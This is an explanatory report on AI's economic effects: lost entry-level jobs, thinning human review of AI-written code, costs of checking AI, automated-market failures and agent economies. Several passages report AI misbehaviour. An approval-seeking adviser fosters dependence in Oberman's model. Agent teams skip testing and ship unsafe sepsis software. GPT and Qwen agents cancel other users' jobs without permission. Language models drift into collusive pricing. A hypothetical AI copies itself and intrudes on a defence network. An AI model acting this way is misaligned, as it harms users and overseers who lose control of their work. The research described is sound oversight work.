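The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US in November 2026. The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote; firms never hired them. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to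 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it has more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programmes, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, raised another doubt after charting payroll data for software developers and customer service staff by age. It found the timing of AI's apparent impact somewhat surprising, because models could do very little in 2022.

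Other evidence is more encouraging. In a Strada Institute survey, 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Both findings could be true because the survey counts employers, not jobs, and a few large companies could have cut hiring by more than many small ones increased it.

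In the layoff trap, never hiring a worker has the same effect as dismissing one, because the wage goes unpaid either way. Spending falls only if the person doesn't earn the money elsewhere. The rest of the US economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment shrank, so total employment grew by about 3.7 million. The missing 1.5 million jobs are less than 1% of the roughly 160 million in the whole economy. Even if none of the people who would have held them had found other work, the effect on spending would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation.

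Profits don't fit the trap either. Business Insider reported in an October 2026 headline, listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, that white-collar business "is thriving even as jobs dry up". The figures so far are consistent with firms using AI to avoid hiring, but they show no sign that firms are destroying their own market by doing so. Such a sign might appear only after much more automation, when the layoffs would be hard to reverse.

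More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, think institutions should act now on AI's economic effects. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports on the open letter they signed in July, which Stanford University's digital economy lab organised. They warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, with risks including "large-scale job displacement" and opportunities including large gains in living standards. They ask leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people. One signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for democratic choices "rather than letting market forces play out".

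The quoted passages mention neither a collapse in demand nor a tax on automation, and signatures show that people are concerned, not how likely any outcome is. People who agree on the need to act can also favor very different policies. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, argues that full employment should take priority over cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. In the layoff model, such jobs would raise η, which narrows the gap without requiring any firm to automate less.

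## Does human oversight weaken as work is automated?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

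The faster work was not visibly worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The results are therefore evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measures could have missed a gradual one.

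Human oversight did change:

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person looked at grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

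Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code on GitHub. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for the heaviest automators, the rate was already only about 50% before they had AI agents, and it then fell below 30%.

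Human checking can decline because it costs too much, it is hard to reward, people come to trust the machine, or everyone leaves it to someone else.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI makes work cheap to produce much faster than it makes work cheap to check. In their model, a firm automates a task once AI costs less than a person's wage, w. A person checks the result only if that costs less than a fixed budget. The cost of a check is

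c = w × t / S,

where t is the time it takes for the quality of the work to become apparent and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. A long wait makes checking expensive because somebody has to answer for the outcome in the meantime.

More computing power lowers the cost of automation but does not change t or S. As a result, there are more and more tasks that AI can do cheaply but that are too expensive to check. Firms may automate these tasks anyway if others would bear most of the damage from mistakes.

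Catalini and colleagues call the resulting bad output a "Trojan Horse" externality, X, and define it as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L.

Suppose AI does 100 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and 90% of the rest matches what they intended. That leaves 4 units that people can't verify and that don't match what they intended. If the amount of AI work grows tenfold and people can verify only 40% of it, with 90% of the rest still matching what they intended, those 4 units become 60, 15 times as much.

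This output competes with human consumption because producing it takes resources such as chips and electricity. The model subtracts X from total output before dividing the rest between consumption and investment. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units and invests 200. People can consume 796 units if X is 4, but only 740 if X is 60. The loss is hard to notice at first because the bad work looks like good work. The paper's examples include software that passes every test but has a flaw that stays hidden until some unusual event, and an AI tutor that keeps students satisfied by giving them the answers.

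Automation can also make future checks more expensive, because people learn to judge work by doing it. In the simplified model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on practical work divided by the rate at which experience fades. If they spend half their time on it and lose 10% of their experience a year, experience settles at 5. If automation cuts practical work to a fifth of their time, experience falls to 2 and every check costs 2.5 times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". As evidence, they cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experienced checkers add to the problem, since their corrections become training data for the next AI. Farboodi and colleagues described the same effect for ordinary work.

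The model has no estimates of how large X is or how fast it grows, so it can show how a "Hollow Economy" might arise but not whether one is likely. Human checking is also scarce in the model partly by definition, because any check a machine can perform, such as running a standard test on a program, counts as ordinary automated work. Some work is also far easier to check than to do. People can rely on a mathematical proof from an AI if they can verify it, even if they don't know how the AI found it.

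The same equations suggest remedies. Training in simulations could replace lost practice. In the example above, S would return to 5 if people spent 30% of their time on this training. Better records and monitoring could reveal mistakes sooner, and halving t halves the cost of a check. Making firms legally liable for the harm their AI does would give them a reason to budget more for checking.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

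Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in 2025 that getting people to check an AI's work attentively becomes more expensive for a firm as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that people have to put effort into reviewing work that is almost always correct.

Suppose that checking an invoice takes $5 worth of effort, and that the checker is paid only for errors found. If the AI gets 10% of invoices wrong, a bonus of $50 per error makes checking worthwhile. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the bonus has to be $5,000. The average cost per invoice is still $5, but each error the company catches now costs 100 times as much. The checker also goes through about 1,000 invoices between bonuses, and is increasingly tempted to skip some or invent an error.

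The company is worse off if it can see whether the final invoice is right but not whether the checker corrected it. With an error rate of 0.1%, checking raises the chance of a correct invoice by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the reward must again be $5,000 to justify $5 of effort. But now the company owes that reward on every correct invoice, including those the AI got right by itself. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids this problem. The proof assumes that pay cannot be negative, so the company cannot fine a checker for each missed error.

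They also propose planting errors as a solution. If the company inserts mistakes into 5% of invoices and pays $100 for each one the checker corrects, the checker earns an average of $5 per invoice checked, however reliable the AI is. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or checkers will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. The method also gives people little practice at finding kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

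Sometimes a firm is right to stop checking automated work. If a wrong invoice costs $1,000 and one in 1,000 is wrong, the average loss is $1 per invoice, less than the cost of a check. If each mistake could instead do $1 million of damage, the average loss at the same error rate would be $1,000 per decision, and checking would be worth the cost. But a firm that would bear only $1,000 of that damage has no financial reason to check, because its own average loss would still be $1. This resembles the layoff trap, in which each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose because of its layoffs.

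Workers who use AI in their own jobs face a similar choice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. Delegating saves effort, but checking uses up some of the savings, and a worker can rationally delegate too much. This still held when the worker could reuse part of a flawed result, so that correcting it took 80% of the effort of doing the task from scratch.

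Firms can save human attention by using it selectively. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people try less hard when the AI's prediction is confident. The best policy in the study automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. Under such a policy, no person sees the AI's confident mistakes, so its success depends on how closely the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

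### Trust that grows with use

People may also stop checking a machine's output because it has usually been right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of driving directions. A driver checks them at first, finds that they are good, and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver's goals have not changed, and the driver can still ignore any instruction.

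Oberman turns this into a model of an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's actions that follow the advice. After each round, it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at 20%, η is 10% and δ is 5%, it rises to 27% after one round and eventually settles at two thirds.

In the model, the AI's reward is the person's approval, and people who already rely on its advice rate it more highly. The AI therefore gains from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that encourages dependence gets 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer, but it also raises ε by one percentage point at the start, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The example assumes that reliance does not fade and that approval counts for 5%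 less with each round of delay.

In a 15-round session, encouraging dependence at the start brings a gain of 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, which is too small to offset the initial loss. One more round raises the gain to 0.102, which is enough. If the relationship has no end, the best strategy is to encourage dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. That figure rises to about 90% if approval loses only 1% of its value per round.

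A safety test before release would miss this, because no single message does much harm. Oberman considers two other safeguards. A fixed cap on the advice's influence limits how much control a person can lose from then on. Erasing the AI's memory and the reliance it has built removes the incentive to encourage dependence, if done often enough. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed, and both restrict helpful advice.

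Oberman's result is a proof about a simplified adviser, with no data on real users. The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out people who learn from advice, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a different route. It also leaves out the loss of skill, which makes it too optimistic, because a driver who has forgotten the roads stays dependent even after the AI's memory is erased.

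The café owner whose software forecasts demand and orders stock could lose control in this way without ever deciding to give it up. Something similar may have happened at the software company, where approvals without comment roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. But reviewers who trusted the AI and reviewers who had run out of time would have produced the same figures. (Whether whole societies can become dependent is a larger question than a model of one person and one adviser can answer.)

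### When nobody checks the whole

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to step in when others could, which they call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents behave similarly. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers.

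In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program never treated anyone by mistake, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

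Teams made up of copies of one model chose less safety than a single copy working alone. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

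The agents in teams mostly kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than the single agent to test the finished product, discover that it would harm patients, or fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases. That advantage shrank to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours, so they explain about 84% of it.

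Srinivasan and colleagues found that many obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having the agents review each other's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. With both measures, the share of cases caught rose 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points, though unevenly across models, and the document alone added 15. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

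The researchers assigned the safety lead themselves, so the improvement is better evidence about causes than the statistical analysis. But they tested only Claude models, and in the news task the three behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. They also used the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might reasonably want a different balance between safety and cost.

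These teams included no people, so the results apply to human oversight only by analogy. At the software company, an AI and a human both reviewed many of the changes, and each could have left the hard questions to the other. The experiments suggest that such a company gains more from giving one person responsibility for the whole result and the power to change it than from adding reviewers.

### Can AI do the checking?

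The use of AI to check work has grown quickly. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted on 60% of valid comments from human reviewers but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI, depending on the tool. Those tools are now outdated. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most changes by 2026, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. This is some evidence that AI can take over part of the work of catching ordinary mistakes.

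AI code review has not clearly made human reviewers' jobs easier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI review with their difficulty keeping up, and the results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem. Interviews suggested that people turn to it because they are already overloaded. Some use it to decide where to look, with 25% having it pick out the parts of a change that most needed their attention and 13% having it choose between changes.

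Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 1% of tasks, and a checker with unrelated weaknesses misses one mistake in ten. The share of tasks with an undetected mistake is 0.1%. If the checker was trained on the same data and misses eight in ten, the share rises to 0.8%, though the company may still believe it is 0.1%. Catalini and colleagues assume the overlap in blind spots is large but do not measure it. Companies can reduce it by using a different model, giving the checker other information, or running mechanical tests.

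People can also check an AI checker by reviewing a random sample of its decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, whether the AI has made ten thousand decisions or ten million. If 0.1% are wrong, the sample has to be about 3,000. Human work therefore does not have to grow in proportion to the machines' output. For common errors, sampling can be nearly as informative as full checking, although Catalini and colleagues treat it as a retreat. It is much weaker protection against a single rare disaster, and the results would arrive too late in a market that can crash within minutes.

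If AI did most of the checking, people could still set the goals, choose the checkers, decide how much risk to accept and stop the system. Those powers are most of what Chin and colleagues require for control. But people would lose their own view of the results, since they would learn about the work mainly from other machines. The software company officially measured success by the number of completed changes, which showed the increase in output but not the decline in human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

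Such targets only help if the reviewers can recognise a mistake. A company that wants people who can overrule an AI reviewer in ten years has to let some of them do work today that AI could do more cheaply. Few companies have much reason to pay for this training on their own, because the people they train can leave for a competitor that didn't train anyone.

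## What have automated markets done so far?

Programs have traded with one another on stock and futures exchanges for decades, so financial markets are a good place to look for automated processes that went wrong faster than people could correct them.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and their September 2010 findings are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes those findings at length and adds an analysis of the individual trades.

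The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In New York time, it went as follows:

- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Prices were already unusually volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce.
- 2:32 to 2:45: The program sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of them. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.
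- 2:45:28: Buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In about half a second, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the index price down by 12.75 points, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumed at 1056.75, and the price rose to 1097 within three minutes.
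- 3:08: The E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

The contract lost 5.1% in 13 minutes and gained 6.4% in the next 23.

The selling program could increase its own sales. Its operators had set it to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume often means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If each contract the program sells leads to five contracts of trading in total, the program sells another 0.45 contracts in the next minute, and its sales level off at about 1.8 times what they would otherwise have been. If each contract sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading, the program would respond by selling more than one additional contract, and its sales would keep growing, as the prices of the two Amazon booksellers did. During the crash, trading volume per minute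 was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders' programs often take the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moves, which leaves slower traders with a worse price. On a calm day, this only brings price changes forward by a few milliseconds. When nearly everyone wants to sell, the programs sell to the last buyers before anyone else can. This practice may also discourage market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell all day, from holding enough in reserve to absorb a large order. The researchers could not measure that effect because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

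CME Group disputed the emphasis on one seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading, and less than 9% of trading while the orders were being carried out. The 9% figure is weak evidence, since that was the program's target. The 1.3% figure is a poor measure of the program's effect at a moment when hardly any buyers were left. The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute up to the pause, enough to fill the last 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders in 23 seconds.

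### Five seconds without trading

A circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, triggered the pause. The pause gave slower buyers time to respond. A single event can't prove the pause caused the recovery, because bargain hunters might have returned anyway. But prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, and nobody had to diagnose the problem first.

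The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares went on falling, partly because small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. Each of those sales could push the price low enough to trigger the next order. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

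Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They also agreed with the SEC on a six-month trial of circuit breakers, which would stop trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. CME Group (2010) wanted similar pauses and uniform price limits across all markets. It had an interest in praising its own system, but shares without such a pause collapsed, which supports its argument.

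Kirilenko and colleagues also prefer pauses to a tax on fast trading, because they expect traders to pass the tax on to slower investors. They recommend reopening the market after a pause with an auction, so that buyers and sellers trade at one price and have less reason to race each other. A pause and auction can restore a price that fell because buyers were briefly lacking, but not the price of a company that has really lost its value.

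### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered, and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one computer that had missed an update. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

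The faulty program divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, and the signal still switched it on in the eighth server. When trading opened, that server kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.

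In this way, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The count of completed shares had provided negative feedback. Losing it was enough, without any positive feedback, for a simple program to repeat itself at machine speed until someone stopped it.

People at Knight had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders. Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

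Technicians looked for the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run the old function too. The staff could see that something was wrong and had the authority to act, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have controls against such errors, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification in March 2012. The firm had also been warned in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed only that fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and the trading losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The exchange's pause in 2010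 had worked because a computer enforced it, whereas Knight's limit depended on a person knowing it and acting on it.

### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow made a slower mistake with Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes at prices based on forecasts of their resale prices. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its inventory grew from 3,142 homes to 9,790, according to GeekWire, which means it doubled about every eight weeks.

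Zillow cut the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). Its homes division lost $422 million before tax that quarter. The company closed Zillow Offers and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. Chief executive Rich Barton said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" was far greater than expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had earlier blamed a labour shortage, and that it was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each.

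A company in this kind of business can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose a program values half of all homes $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If owners accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 every time. Speed doesn't cause this problem, but growth made it worse, because a company doesn't know what a house will sell for until months after buying it, and by then it may own three times as many houses.

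Zillow's managers could still stop buying homes, and they had a strong reason to because the company itself bore the loss. They stopped in response to quarterly results, which arrived late, but Zillow still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. A smaller company growing at the same rate might have run out of money before it discovered its losses.

### Prices that settle too high

Some feedback loops do harm without causing a crash. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day when they compete on price and €150 when both charge more. If one undercuts the other, it earns €200 that day. Its rival then matches the low price for two days before both raise their prices again. The station that cut its price gains €50 on the first day and loses €100 over the next two. Software can learn by trial and error that cutting prices loses money, even if the companies have never communicated. The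 rival's response to each cut is negative feedback, and it keeps customers paying more than they would if the stations competed.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulated two simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate and could remember only the last round of prices. In the main version, each product cost 1 to make. Competing firms would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.92. The programs learned prices that earned them, on average, about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. With four sellers, that share fell to 56%. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level.

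The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, so the simulation alone was a poor guide to real shops. The result also depends on how the software learns. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices were close to the competitive level if a program could also calculate what it would have earned at prices it had not tried.

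The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

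This pattern suggests that competition weakened. If the software had only predicted demand better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the software and may have misjudged which stations used it.

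Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market for 300 rounds. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version of the instructions added a warning against actions that would harm profitability, and the other added a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, and were higher with the first. The models' written reasoning often expressed concern about starting a price war. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment showed that a small change in wording could affect prices, and a manager could easily choose wording that raises them without realising it.

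Competition law generally punishes companies for agreeing on prices, not for charging high ones. If two programs arrive at high prices without an agreement, it may be unclear who has broken the law. The harm is also hard to notice. A 28% increase in a margin of 8 cents a litre is about 2 cents, and petrol prices often move by more than that in a day.

The record so far suggests that faster failures are not always harder to correct. In the Flash Crash, a rule written in advance stopped trading within a fraction of a second. Knight had no such rule and lost about $10 million a minute until its staff stopped the orders. Both failures were obvious within the hour. But economists needed years of price data to find the higher petrol margins, and an automatic pause would not have helped, because prices never moved abnormally.

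### AI agents with different users

Pricing programs do one job, but AI agents can also negotiate, book and buy, and they increasingly deal with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. In some, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, software developers shared a queue for testing their changes before a deadline, or patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

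The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows the share of urgent patients treated in time without another patient losing out.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

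In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. In the group orders, at least 94% of requests were sent to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the request when it placed the order only about half to two thirds of the time, because it ordered before reading its messages.

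Simple rules helped a great deal, but each setting needed its own remedy. When software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them unchanged. At the clinic, extra instructions raised the team's result from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's. Putting one agent in charge improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only one agent place the group's order had almost no effect.

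Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this behavior usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group of agents can therefore produce more in total while individual users lose control of their own work, and measuring only the total would miss that loss.

The comparison is biased toward central control because the single agent received everyone's requests directly, which Hayek's planning board could never do. The agents also had no money, so a researcher with an urgent job could not pay a colleague to wait.

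Agents can also do badly because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents saw the same records and chose where to send their requests. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6 of 8 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Across all groups, the most popular option drew almost the same share of requests in both cases, but different numbers spread the requests more evenly within each group. A second model, Gemini, also improved, while a third, Haiku, made the same choice every time. In a financial market, programs that respond alike to the same news could all try to sell at once. This experiment involved no prices, though, and prices might have given some agents a reason to choose differently.

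Bansal and colleagues tested agents in a simulated market in their 2025 study *Magentic Marketplace*. Some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the most efficient outcome when the right seller was easy to find, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Businesses in such a market would compete to reply quickly, leaving people even less time to intervene.

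### The sandbox economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect negotiation between agents to speed up as stock trading did. They call the markets in which agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by origin and permeability. People may design a sandbox economy deliberately, or it may emerge as more people use agents. Permeability is how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

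Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think the world is heading for something close to a fully permeable agent economy that emerges by itself. That would be the existing economy with agents in it, unlike a closed test market set up by a regulator, which would be deliberate and nearly impermeable. They cite the Flash Crash as an example of what could spread from a permeable agent economy. They also describe a slower loop in which people who can afford better agents get better deals, which leaves them with more money for better agents.

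No company alone can make the economy less permeable, because its competitors could keep connecting their agents to everything. A completely sealed economy would also be useless, since agents have to buy and sell things that people want. The paper therefore proposes partial barriers, such as separate currencies for agents, with rules and some human oversight when those currencies are exchanged for ordinary money. These barriers could slow the spread of a crisis, but they would not protect people whose savings were already in the agent economy.

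They propose three levels of oversight for activity within the market. AI monitors would flag suspicious transactions as they happen. Automated systems would then freeze an account or a payment while they collect evidence, and only the most difficult or serious cases would go to people. Records that nobody can alter would let investigators find out what went wrong.

This resembles the pause that ended the crash in the E-mini, but it requires much more judgement. An exchange can measure a fall in price exactly, whereas an AI monitor has to recognise fraud or manipulation that may look like ordinary trade. Human reviewers could also be overwhelmed by the number of cases. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day, the monitors flag one in a thousand, and automated systems settle 95% of those. People must then review 50 cases a day. If trade grows tenfold, they must review 500, unless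 the automated systems settle 99.5%. As trade grows, people can keep up only by leaving a larger share of the decisions to machines. Mistaken freezes also do harm, for example when they stop an agent from paying for medicine.

The paper also recommends digital credentials that prove an agent's record, and trials on limited tasks, such as running a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Such trials would supply missing evidence, since most of what researchers know about agent economies comes from short simulations in which nobody can lose real money.

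### Who is liable for an agent?

Knight Capital was easy to fine because the SEC knew whose computers had sent the orders. It may be much harder to identify who is responsible for the actions of AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who asks an AI to speed up their home internet. The AI creates 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later, federal investigators arrive to look into unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the companies behind the others all say theirs behaved properly.

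Arbel and colleagues describe two identity problems that AI agents pose for the law. The first, thin identity, is connecting each action to a responsible human. The second, thick identity, is telling the agents apart, which matters because they increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They propose solving both with the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace it to the owners.

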